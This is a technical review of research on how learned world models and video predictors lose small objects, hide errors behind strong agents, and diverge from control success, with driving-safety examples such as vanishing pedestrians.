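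Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to rebuild images, keeps the ball in frames from a game. They trained it on 10,000 frames, then let an already trained agent play while seeing only the rebuilt frames. The agent's average score was 14 with real frames and −8 with rebuilt ones. According to Rupprecht and colleagues, a single pixel adds so little to the total error that the autoencoder never learns to draw the ball.

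They then changed the training loss. Weighting each pixel's error by its influence on the agent's choice of action raised the score to 4. Adding a penalty whenever the agent's outputs differed between the real and rebuilt frames brought it back to 14. In another game, Q\*bert, the agent scored 64 on real frames and 26 on ordinary rebuilt ones. Both changes together raised the score on rebuilt frames only to 31.

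### Object vanishing in Dreamer

In a world model such as Dreamer, the policy learns from the latent state, so it can't learn to use an object that the latent state omits. *Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) called this problem "object vanishing". In several simulated robot tasks, an early version of Dreamer failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in their correct positions. The paper's explanation is the same as the one for Pong: textures that fill most of the image dominate the error, so training does little to make the encoder record anything small.

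To address this, Dreaming modifies Dreamer to train without a decoder. It learns latent states that can be matched to the right image among many others. On a task where an arm has to reach a small target, Dreamer scored 8 out of a possible 1,000 and Dreaming scored 868. With a larger target, they scored 947 and 905, which suggests that Dreamer's problem was the target's small size.

The pixel loss may not explain the whole gap, though. An earlier version of Dreamer without a decoder scored only 115 on the small target, and Dreaming scored 11 when Okada and Taniguchi stopped randomly cropping its training images.

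Dreaming also lost information that Dreamer had kept. It did worse than Dreamer on three of four locomotion tasks, scoring 469 against Dreamer's 955 at making a two-legged robot walk. The camera follows the robot in these tasks, so the robot's speed is visible mainly in the floor moving past. Okada and Taniguchi trained a separate decoder only to inspect what the latent state contained. In the running cheetah task, the floor's checked pattern was missing from the decoded images. They suspect that the robot's posture was enough to tell the images apart, so the training didn't require the latent state to represent the floor.

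### Five Pong agents and their frozen world models

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues examined whether agents that play well contain good world models. They reproduced five published agents. Training repeats three steps: playing the real game, updating the world model on the recordings, and improving the policy inside the world model. After training, they froze the five world models and tested them separately from their agents.

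In the first test, Lu and colleagues used a policy trained on the real game, independently of the five world models. The policy chose each action from a generated frame, and the world model then generated the next frame. All five models made visible mistakes. The researchers picked representative failures by eye and did not count how often each kind occurred.

For the second test, they trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's own training method, and then had each policy play 20 real games.

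| World model | Original agent's score | New policy's score | Example of a failure in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | The ball disappears |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | The player's paddle disappears |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | The ball and paddle collide in an impossible way |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | The ball reverses direction for no reason |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | The model responds wrongly to actions |

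Four of the scores fell by more than 29 points. DreamerV3's fell by less, but it was already losing and could hardly go lower. Each result comes from a single training run. Lu and colleagues also ran the second test on 26 Atari games. They left out DIAMOND because each game would have taken about 17 days of computing. The new policies scored lower than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

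The study shows that a high game score is poor evidence that a world model is accurate. It does not report pixel-level errors, so it can't show that these models would have scored well on PSNR.

### Why a good agent can hide a bad world model

In the real game, an agent receives a new frame before each action, so it sees the ball on the screen even if the ball vanished from a rollout during training.

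Errors in the world model also do less harm during training, because the model only needs to be useful near the situations the current policy gets into. If the policy starts to exploit a mistake in the model, its next real games provide data that can correct the mistake. A new policy in a frozen model tries moves that the model may never have had to predict, and there is no new data to correct the errors. Lu and colleagues found that the original policies produced consistent-looking rollouts in the same models that failed under the outside policy.

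To test this explanation, they froze each world model partway through training or at the end of the normal schedule, then kept training the policy. DreamerV3 scored 1.0 with continued world model updates and −19 or worse without them. DIAMOND dropped from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. But Simulus did better with a frozen model, and STORM showed no clear pattern, so constant correction explains only part of the gap.

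This matters if a company wants to reuse a driving agent's world model as a simulator for testing a different policy. Neither the first agent's good driving record nor clean rollouts under its own policy would show that the simulator is reliable.

### Adding weight to the ball

Lu and colleagues then tried to repair the models by adding a term to the training loss. They used a segmentation model, which outlines objects in images, to find the ball in each recorded frame. If $B$ is the set of values inside the ball and $|B|$ is how many there are, the extra term is

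$$\frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a value in the real frame, $y_i$ is the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. In frames without a ball, the term is zero. Because it averages over the ball alone, the ball's size no longer matters. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image and $\lambda$ is 0.1, an error in a ball pixel counts about 100 times as much as the same error elsewhere.

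For a fair comparison, they trained all the models on the same 100,000 recorded steps and trained the same kind of image-based policy inside each. The table gives each model's average score in the real game over three training runs.

| World model | No ball term | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −21.0 | −13.4 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | −18.7 | −20.8 |
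| TWISTER | −20.3 | −21.0 | −16.1 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | −8.0 | −20.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

With the best setting, four models improved by 6 to 12 points, though every policy still lost on average. The wrong setting often made results worse. The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues used the same scores to choose the best of three settings. STORM's main fault was how it responded to actions, and predicting the ball's pixels more accurately would not fix that.

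The choice of recordings could matter even more than the ball term. Training Simulus on games played by the STORM agent instead of the DIAMOND agent raised its score without any ball term from −16.8 to 1.0.

### Encoder, dynamics or decoder?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that gaps in the training data are the main cause of such failures. By hallucination they mean output that looks plausible but departs from reality. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and identified three kinds of failure:

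- **Perceptual:** the encoder and decoder rebuild the scene wrongly before the model has predicted anything. For example, an unfamiliar maze might come back with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-ignored:** the dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state, gives nearly the same prediction whatever the action. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, the model is ignoring the actions.
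- **Scene-diverging:** a rollout arrives at something impossible, such as a Pong ball that teleports back into play after a point.

A perceptual failure could mean that the encoder never recorded the object or that the decoder failed to draw it. In the second case, a policy that uses the latent state can still react to the object.

A probe, a small network trained to read one fact from the latent state, can help tell these cases apart. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues used probes in *STARWM* (2026) on a test in which a coloured shape appears over random video backgrounds. With DreamerV3, the probe's accuracy at naming the shape fell sharply over 15 predicted steps. This suggests that the encoder had recorded the shape and the dynamics model then lost it.

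Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model is refining it from noise. The third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. All three divide by the amount of motion in the scene.

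On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal's correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in absolute value. Hansen and Wang also report how well the signals rank failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. The amount of motion alone scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the signals added very little for diverging scenes. Hansen and Wang give no such scores for perceptual failures.

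Their test for divergence also relies on PSNR, so it can miss a vanished object. A rollout counts as divergent if its PSNR is no better than that of repeating the last real frame. Suppose a ball crosses an otherwise still screen. The repeated frame is wrong both where the ball was and where it is now (the double penalty), so it has twice the error of a rollout that deletes the ball but is otherwise perfect. That rollout beats the repeated frame by 3 decibels, about the average gain of their model across the 200 tasks, and does not count as divergent.

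To prevent hallucinations, Hansen and Wang first rebalanced the training data so that each task appeared equally often. Across the 200 tasks, this improved reconstruction by 0.44 decibels and rollouts by 0.88 decibels. The model also responded more to actions, as its action ratio (the error with shuffled actions divided by the error with the correct ones) rose by 0.29. Rebalancing only the encoder and decoder's training improved reconstruction but barely affected the response to actions, while rebalancing only the dynamics model's training improved the response to actions but barely affected reconstruction.

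The problem was much larger on 10 tasks that the model had never seen, where reconstructions had a PSNR of 17 decibels. Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings per task by steering towards situations where the first warning signal was high. Training on these recordings raised the PSNR to 36 decibels and the action ratio from 1.29 to 2.00. Rollouts went from 12.5 decibels worse than a repeated frame to 3 decibels better. The encoder and decoder had to be retrained along with the dynamics model. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics model, using recordings of random actions, rollouts were still 11 decibels worse than a repeated frame.

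Better image reconstruction did not always improve control. With the targeted recordings, a planner's score on the new tasks rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings of random actions improved reconstruction almost as much, to 35.8 decibels, but the planner's score fell to 0.228. These scores come from only three attempts per task, so the differences may be partly noise.

Missing data can't fully explain why learned models lose small objects. A Pong ball is on the screen for much of the game, and Rupprecht and colleagues recovered the agent's score by changing only the loss function.

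### Weighting pixels by the policy's gradient

Lu and colleagues had to tell the training program that the ball mattered. In 2024, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, in *Policy-shaped prediction*, proposed getting this information from the policy. Their method changes how DreamerV3's world model learns to rebuild images:

1. Add up the numbers that describe the policy's expected action, and calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the total. The size of this gradient is the pixel's raw weight.
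2. Cap the largest 1% of the raw weights.
3. Divide the frame into objects with a segmentation model, and give each pixel the average weight of its object. This smooths out the noise in the gradients of single pixels.
4. Rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the image, then multiply them by 0.9 and add 0.1.
5. Multiply each pixel's squared error by its weight during training.

In the earlier example, erasing a distant pedestrian added 0.00039 to the image's MSE. If the policy's raw weight for the pedestrian is 50 times the image's average, the final weight is 45.1 and the penalty rises to about 0.018.

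Hutson and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated cheetah running in front of a grid of coloured squares. The squares were irrelevant to the task but predictable, because they changed according to the time and the cheetah's last action. DreamerV3 reproduced the squares accurately but lost parts of the cheetah. Its average score was 158, compared with 383 for the new method. An agent without a world model scored 565, so the new method only partly fixed the problem. On the harder task of standing on one leg, only one of three training runs succeeded.

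The method also discourages the encoder from recording the agent's last action, which the dynamics model already receives. This change alone raised the cheetah's score to 324. Raw pixel weights alone raised it to 379, but on an ordinary background they lowered the score from 521 to 418, while the complete method scored 712.

### Rebuilding only what a mask selects

*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) introduced Segmentation Dreamer, which relies on a person to decide what matters. The encoder receives the whole image, but the decoder only has to rebuild the parts that a mask marks as relevant. With perfect masks from the simulator, the agents performed about as well against moving video backgrounds as ordinary Dreamer did without those backgrounds.

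The exception was the running cheetah. Kim and colleagues had included the cheetah's body in the mask but not the ground, and they think this explains the lower score. The ground is easy to overlook because it does not look like an object.

Automatic masks introduce further errors. If the segmentation model misses a leg, the target image has no leg, and the world model learns to leave it out. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues trained a second mask predictor inside the world model. If this predictor marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model does not, the program ignores the image error at that pixel. This raised the cheetah's score from 486 to 619 and a running two-legged robot's from 557 to 730.

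The second predictor learns from the segmentation model's masks, so it can restore an object that is missing from some masks but probably not one that is missing from all of them. Small objects are the hardest to segment. On one reaching task, a segmentation model adapted with a single example could not outline the small relevant objects well enough, and the agent did poorly.

### Choosing where to look

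*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, August 2026) presents an attention method that chooses image regions without a person or a segmentation model. It divides a 64 by 64 image into an 8 by 8 grid of cells. Before each new frame arrives, a small network uses the previous latent state to set how much attention each cell gets. The program dims the cells with low attention and passes the result to the encoder. The decoder has to rebuild only this dimmed image.

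A penalty on total attention trains the network to attend to as little as possible. To keep attention from dropping to zero, another part of the model is trained to infer the agent's action from the change between two frames. This task, called inverse dynamics, draws attention to whatever the agent's actions affect, such as the cheetah's legs.

With distracting backgrounds, TaskSense beat DreamerV3 on all six tasks, averaging 490 against 397. With ordinary backgrounds, TaskSense's average was 9% lower than DreamerV3's, although Islam and Huber describe the results as a match, and it scored 474 against DreamerV3's 724 at making the two-legged robot run.

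### Hazards that the weights leave out

All these methods reduce the penalty for losing whatever they treat as unimportant. If the policy does not react to pedestrians, Policy-Shaped Prediction gives them a weight of 0.1. The penalty for erasing the distant pedestrian then falls tenfold, from 0.00039 to 0.000039, which worsens the original problem.

A policy like this can easily arise. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated images of situations where the agent expected a low reward. The images contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they put the agent among pedestrians who were looking at their phones, it ran people over. It had never encountered this hazard in training, so its gradients would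 probably have given pedestrians little weight.

Objects with low weight can still appear in the generated images. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and it usually died of suffocation. The weight maps focused on the submarine and nearby enemies, but the generated images still included the oxygen gauge.

Hutson and colleagues keep the uniform share of 0.1 partly so that the agent can recover from a bad start, when both the policy and the world model are poor. Their agent also adapted quickly to a changed task, but it did so by learning from new rewards. A car that learned about pedestrians this way would first need collisions or near misses to learn from, at least in a simulator.

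Inverse dynamics has a similar weakness. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that reveal an agent's actions may not be the ones that matter for its long-term reward. Zhang and colleagues, who also use inverse dynamics to train attention, note that it provides no useful signal about things the agent's actions don't affect. Adding reward prediction helped their model follow relevant objects the agent wasn't moving, but it only works for hazards that have already affected the reward.

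TaskSense can also dim an object that has just appeared, because it sets its attention values before it receives the new frame. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars into a cell with an attention value of 0.1. The program dims the child to a tenth of normal brightness before the encoder receives the image. It dims the decoder's target too, so the squared error for leaving the child out falls by a factor of 100.

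A mask based on a list of hazards doesn't require bad experiences, because someone can give pedestrians extra weight before the car has ever come close to one. Lu and colleagues weighted the ball this way, and some driving models do the same with bounding boxes. Lu and colleagues point out that this approach works for things with a clear location in the image, but not for general rules or physical mechanisms. Someone must also think of the hazard in advance, and a list of pedestrians and vehicles gives no extra weight to a ladder that has fallen off a van.

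## Do better prediction scores lead to better control?

Better prediction scores often come with better control when researchers compare larger and smaller versions of the same model on simple simulated tasks. But when they compare different models, or the same model trained with different losses, the one with the best score often controls a robot worse than the others.

### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent trains a model on recorded experience and then uses it to find actions that earn a high reward. The training improves the model's predictions but doesn't optimize for reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a "half cheetah" run. Their models predicted the system's state instead of generating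 images, so the results show that the problem isn't limited to models that predict pixels.

They trained 1,000 models for the pole and 2,400 for the cheetah. For each model, they measured the log-likelihood of its one-step predictions and the average reward a planner earned with it over ten trials. When likelihood was measured on recordings of expert performance, models with higher likelihood tended to lead to more reward, though with many exceptions. When it was measured on data covering the full range of states, it had no clear relationship with reward.

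A planner that balances the pole well rarely encounters a pole that has nearly fallen over, so it can still do well with a model that is wrong about such states. This complicates safety testing, because the recordings on which likelihood best predicts reward may be the ones with the fewest accidents.

The two measures also diverged during training. With data covering the full range of states, the pole-balancing reward peaked and then fell, while the error on held-out data was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the training set. Choosing the version with the lowest error would therefore have given a worse controller than choosing an earlier one.

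Lambert and colleagues then deliberately built a model that predicts well but controls badly. They took a trained model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and adjusted only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. They used a search algorithm to find changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions looked much the same as before except around one time step, where a small change in the model's predictions led to a very different outcome. The experiment proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

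As a partial remedy, they gave more weight to training data near the best known way of doing the task. If $d^*$ is the distance of a data point from that trajectory, its error gets the weight

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

with $c$ chosen so that points on the trajectory have a weight of 1. A point at a distance of 3 then counts 5% as much. This improved control when there was little training data, but with more data the results became more variable. Control also got worse when Lambert and colleagues used only data very close to the best trajectory, because the model was then unreliable whenever the planner strayed from it.

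The method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. It could also be dangerous for the dashcam car. The car's best trajectory never comes close to hitting anyone, so the method would give very little weight to near misses, where the car most needs accurate predictions.

### Video prediction on robot tasks

*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) makes a similar comparison with models that generate images. Its benchmark, VP2, plugs each model into the same planner, which controls a simulated robot arm. At every step, the planner samples 200 action sequences (800 for opening a slide or drawer) and uses the model to generate the next ten frames for each. It compares these frames with a picture of the goal and, on the desk tasks, also scores them with a classifier trained to recognise success. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and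 plans again from a new camera image.

Tian and colleagues trained two video predictors, FitVid and SVG′, with three losses: MSE alone, MSE plus LPIPS, and MSE plus ten times LPIPS. The table shows the results for pushing an upright block off a table and opening a slide. Lower FVD and higher SSIM are better, and SSIM is multiplied by 100.

| Model and loss | Block: FVD | Block: SSIM | Block: success | Slide: FVD | Slide: SSIM | Slide: success |
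|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid, MSE | 20.5 | 94.4 | 50% | 15.1 | 95.8 | 38% |
| FitVid, MSE + LPIPS | 9.8 | 93.3 | 75% | 10.2 | 94.9 | 36% |
| FitVid, MSE + 10 × LPIPS | 7.3 | 92.8 | 83% | 9.8 | 93.6 | 13% |
| SVG′, MSE | 18.3 | 91.3 | 47% | 22.5 | 90.6 | 58% |
| SVG′, MSE + LPIPS | 11.0 | 90.9 | 68% | 4.9 | 89.7 | 10% |
| SVG′, MSE + 10 × LPIPS | 18.9 | 90.4 | 20% | 22.6 | 88.2 | 10% |

FVD predicted success well for the block. As FitVid's FVD fell from 20.5 to 7.3, its success rate rose from 50% to 83%, and the correlation between FVD and success across all six rows is −0.86. For the slide, the correlation is 0.43, so models with better (lower) FVD tended to succeed less often. The model with by far the best FVD, 4.9, opened the slide in only 10% of attempts, while one with an FVD of 22.5 succeeded in 58%.

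SSIM would have led to different mistakes. FitVid's SSIM and LPIPS scores both got worse as it improved at pushing the block. For the slide, SSIM ranked the three versions of SVG′ reasonably but rated all three versions of FitVid above the SVG′ model that worked best.

In a separate set of pushing tasks, SVG′ trained on MSE had worse FVD, LPIPS and SSIM scores than FitVid trained on MSE plus LPIPS. SVG′ still succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 67% for FitVid.

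A good-looking prediction can still fail. In one example, a model generated crisp frames in which the slide moved on its own. If the predicted slide opens whatever the arm does, the planner has no basis for choosing actions that push it.

The desk tasks average only 30 set-ups each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the largest differences are too big to be noise. The comparison doesn't include PSNR, so it is better evidence about perceptual scores than about pixel-level prediction error.

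### Do newer video models close the gap?

Video generators have become far more realistic since VP2, but how realistic their videos look is still a poor guide to how useful they are. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an agent proposed several plans, generated a video of each one, and chose between them. In one test, the agent moved around simulated buildings to identify objects that were partly hidden or seen from awkward angles. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. After further training on recordings paired with actions, Wan2.1 raised the success rate to 62.6%.

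Automated ratings of how attractive and clear the frames looked did not reliably predict success. The study's controllability score was a better predictor. This score is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted frames and the frames the actions actually produced. So a perceptual score can be informative if it measures whether the model responds correctly to actions. But the further training improved both controllability and success, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other.

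The gains almost disappeared when the agent had to handle objects with a robot arm. It succeeded in 44.5% of attempts without a world model and 46.5% with the best one, a difference of four attempts in 200.

*WorldArena*, by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), averages 16 measures of video quality into one score. These include sharpness and attractiveness, but also whether the robot's arm follows the right path. Across the tested models, the score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of robot policies trained on generated data, and 0.360 with success when the model's predictions were turned directly into actions.

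The two lower correlations are weak evidence, because the robot tests included only six models and correlations of that size could easily arise by chance. There was also little variation in planning ability to explain. The six models averaged between 10.5% and 20.5% success over two tasks, while a policy trained on real data averaged 71.5%. The tests also left out Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two commercial generators with the most attractive videos.

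In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) added predictions of touch, which are images showing how a sensor on the gripper deforms. They tested three world models on plugging in an HDMI cable and lifting a bottle.

| World model | Touch PSNR | Touch SSIM | HDMI success | Bottle success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 13.36 | 0.456 | 0% | 0% |
| Vidar | 13.97 | 0.278 | 70% | 0% |
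| Wan2.2 | 21.26 | 0.746 | 100% | 0% |

Genie Envisioner had a much better SSIM than Vidar but never plugged in the cable. PSNR ranked the three models correctly for this task, though the first two were almost tied. Neither score predicted that all three would fail to lift the bottle, which a simpler policy without a world model did 80% of the time.

Counting specific mistakes may work better than grading whole videos. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked objects in generated robot videos and counted how often they appeared, vanished or moved when they shouldn't have. On recordings of a humanoid robot called GR1, Nvidia's Cosmos Predict2 had a severity score (lower is better) of 0.406, compared with 0.501 for the newer Predict2.5. Robot policies built from the two models ranked in the same order, with success rates of 95.45% for Predict2 and 86.70% for Predict2.5 on a different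 set of simulated tasks.

With only two models, the rankings had an even chance of matching by luck, and Khose and colleagues call the result a single-pair test. The match also depended on the recordings used. On videos of a two-armed robot doing kitchen tasks, Predict2 had a slightly worse severity score than Predict2.5, so a team relying on those videos would have picked Predict2.5, which led to the weaker policy.

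The GR1 results also show that an average can hide severe failures. Many clips were about equally good under both models, but Predict2.5 produced a cluster of clips with the worst possible severity, often from scenes that Predict2 handled cleanly.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner can rate a plan highly because the model predicts its outcome incorrectly. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to come across such a plan.

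Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road, and the dashcam car's planner compares braking with 200 slightly different ways of driving on. The world model is accurate except that it deletes the pedestrian in 1% of rollouts, at random. The chance that at least one of the 200 rollouts shows an empty road is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If the planner is designed to avoid delay when nobody is in danger, it will choose that rollout over braking. An error that affects 1% of predictions therefore leads to the wrong decision 87% of the time. Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost also magnifies small errors. If 200 plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted costs follow a bell curve, the chosen plan's predicted cost will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations too low.

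Averaging harm over several rollouts of each plan would help if the model deletes the pedestrian at random, but not if it does so every time the car takes a certain path. Planning again after each camera image gives the car another chance to brake, but the same mistake can recur until it is too late.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out an accurate model's few errors, as Dann and colleagues warned, but may also do well with an inaccurate model if it never visits the states where the errors occur. Which errors matter therefore depends on the states the planner leads the agent to visit, and these are determined only after the prediction test.

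More searching sometimes helps. In World-in-World, increasing the number of world model predictions from 3 to 11 per episode raised one model's success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%. Jin and colleagues trained policies inside seven world models, on two tasks and with three ways of calculating the reward. All 42 policies did better in the original simulator than the policy they started from. On one task, the best policy's success rate rose from 43.75% to 75%, though training in the simulator itself reached 87.3%. These figures are the best results reached during training, so they would not show whether a policy later got worse by exploiting the model.

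One common defence is to penalise plans when the model seems unreliable. Tian and colleagues trained four copies of a video predictor and lowered a plan's score when their predictions disagreed. This slightly improved success at pushing the block, made little difference to pressing a button, and slightly reduced success at opening the slide. The method misses errors that all four copies share, and a shared error is likely if none of them learned to keep small objects in its predictions.

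Eysenbach and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell real transitions from generated ones. If $p$ is the real probability of the next state and $q$ the model's, they add to the reward for each step the term

$$\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} \approx \log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

where $C$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the transition is real. A transition with a 1% chance of being real gets a penalty of 4.6, which discourages the policy from relying on it. Their method trains the model and the policy on the same objective, which is guaranteed not to overstate the policy's real performance if the classifier is perfect.

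This works well against impossible events, such as a car passing through a wall, but much less well against omissions. If the model always shows the pedestrian at the kerb staying put, that outcome has a true probability of 0.9, so even a perfect classifier gives a penalty of only $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.11. In this method, that is roughly the same as losing 10% of the total reward. The method also assumes that all rewards are positive, so an agent that crashes can lose only its future reward. Such a small penalty may not make the car brake.

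### When image accuracy does predict performance

The strongest evidence for ordinary prediction scores comes from Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*. They built several sizes of two world models, one that predicts each image from earlier images and one that predicts latent states, and used them for planning on seven simulated control tasks. They calculated the correlation between each model's image prediction error and its final task score, which could range from 0 to 1,000. A correlation near −1 means that lower error went with better control. The table gives these correlations and the standard deviation of the scores across sizes.

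| Task | Image model: correlation | Standard deviation | Latent model: correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | −0.96 | 111 | −0.92 | 60 |
| Swinging up a pole | −0.94 | 112 | −0.74 | 51 |
| Balancing a pole | −0.93 | 108 | −0.81 | 93 |
| Two-legged walking | −0.72 | 89 | −0.26 | 149 |
| Reaching a target | −0.36 | 277 | −0.88 | 10 |
| Spinning an object | −0.08 | 87 | −0.03 | 25 |
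| Catching a ball in a cup | 0.08 | 32 | −0.03 | 3 |

Image error predicted control scores very well on the first three tasks. On the ball-and-cup task, every version scored close to the maximum, so there was little variation to predict. That explanation doesn't apply to spinning an object, where the image model's scores varied widely but had almost no relation to image error.

The accuracy of a model's reward predictions was a worse guide to its final score than the accuracy of its image predictions. The correlation between reward error and final score ranged from −0.85 to 0.94, so on some tasks models with larger reward errors tended to score higher. Models that predicted only rewards also did poorly on several tasks. When all the models learned from the same recordings, the reward-only model scored 217 at making the cheetah run, while the model that predicted images and calculated rewards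 from them scored 503. In another experiment, scores rose with the share of the image that the model had to predict.

A value-equivalent model can in theory ignore most of an image, but a network may need the detailed feedback from images to learn anything useful. This is a serious objection to scoring or training a model only on what seems relevant to the task. In their summary of *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021) call image prediction a key ingredient of successful agents.

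The results probably differ from VP2's in large part because of how the experiments were designed. Shrinking a network tends to make all its predictions worse, including the important ones, so image error becomes a measure of general ability. Tian and colleagues changed the loss and the type of model, which can improve some parts of a prediction while making others worse. The control tasks also have simple scenes, and the reward often depends on the robot's own body, which is large in the image.

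Each agent in the main comparison also gathered its own training data, so a model could score well because it explored better. When Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained five model designs on the same recordings, the ranking changed. On these recordings, lower reward error usually went with a higher score. The correlation was −0.98 for the cheetah, but it was positive for balancing a pole, at 0.86. Some learned models even beat a perfect simulator at balancing a pole, which was possible because the planner looked only a short way ahead.

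Still, accurate predictions can help. In a test with a bottle, Jin and colleagues gave a robot's action program the true future images instead of generated ones, and it succeeded 66% of the time. It succeeded 32% of the time with no future images and 33% with the true images in a scrambled order.

### Task success is not safety

The main results of these experiments are rewards, success rates, task progress and path length. None of the experiments was designed to measure harm. Khose and colleagues weight the mistakes in a video by "relative downstream harm", by which they mean damage to a policy's training, not injury to people.

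A success rate doesn't measure how a robot fails. If two robots each succeed in 90% of attempts, one might stop short when it fails, while the other might swing its arm into someone. A robot that never moves is safer than both, but its success rate is zero. A success rate also doesn't measure what happens during a successful attempt. VP2 judges an attempt by the simulator's final state, and in two of its tasks the goal is to push a block off a table, regardless of what the block might land on.

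Most of these experiments would be too small to show that injuries are rare, even if researchers had counted them. Jin and colleagues ran 10 to 20 trials per condition on a physical robot. If a robot completes 20 trials without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as 14% per trial, at the 95% confidence level.

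## What do driving video models get wrong about people, vehicles and crashes?

Driving video models sometimes make road users disappear too early, and when a crash is about to happen, they usually generate a future without the crash. Visual realism scores such as FVD are poor at detecting either fault. Much of the evidence comes from recordings of real streets and accidents, so it is more relevant to the dashcam car than results from games and robot arms.

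### What Vista gained and lost

Developers often build a driving model by fine-tuning (further training) a general video generator on driving footage. Vista, a driving world model from 2024, was built this way from Stable Video Diffusion. In *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving with labelled boxes around road users.

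Vista's videos look better than Stable Video Diffusion's, with an FVD of 89.4 compared with 128.4 (lower is better). When Chang and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o compare 1,000 pairs of generated images, it picked Vista's 74% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then measured whether people, vehicles and animals stay in the picture for the right length of time. A tracking program started from each road user's labelled box and followed that road user through 2.5 seconds of generated video. The table includes a third model, "replay", which they fine-tuned on a mixture of driving and other videos.

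| | Stable Video Diffusion | Vista | Replay model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 128.4 | 89.4 | 124.6 |
| Road users present for the right time | 63.5% | 62.8% | 63.3% |
| Road users that vanish too early | 11.0% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Road users that stay too long | 25.5% | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Recall | 85.2% | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Precision | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| Clips that stop correctly at a red light | 30% | 12% | 30% |

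Recall falls when road users vanish too early, and precision falls when they stay too long. Vista has lower recall but higher precision than Stable Video Diffusion, and the two get the duration right about equally often. Vista's errors are worse for the dashcam car, because a pedestrian who vanishes is more dangerous than one who lingers, but a metric that treats both errors alike would rate the two models about equally. Vista's recall was still lower on clips from the part of nuScenes used to train it, at 79.3% against 81.2% for Stable Video Diffusion, so unfamiliar streets don't explain the result.

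Chang and colleagues tested traffic rules on 200 hand-picked clips with red lights or signs that allow only a left or right turn. People judged whether the car carrying the camera obeyed the rule in the generated video. Stable Video Diffusion and Vista both obeyed the turn signs in only 5% of cases, typically when the car was already halfway through the turn. At red lights, Stable Video Diffusion stopped correctly in 30% of clips and Vista in 12%. The correct stops were often behind a queue of stationary cars, so the models may have been continuing the queue rather than responding to the light.

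### Why looks and motion can come apart

Chang and colleagues blame the repetitiveness of driving footage. In nuScenes, a road user moves across about 11% of the image's width and less than 1% of its height in 2.5 seconds, on average. The road and buildings move past in much the same way from clip to clip. A model can therefore make its videos look much better by sharpening the scenery and continuing the camera's forward motion, even if it gets the pedestrians wrong. Footage from a head-mounted camera is more varied, so a model has to predict the motion correctly for its video to look right.

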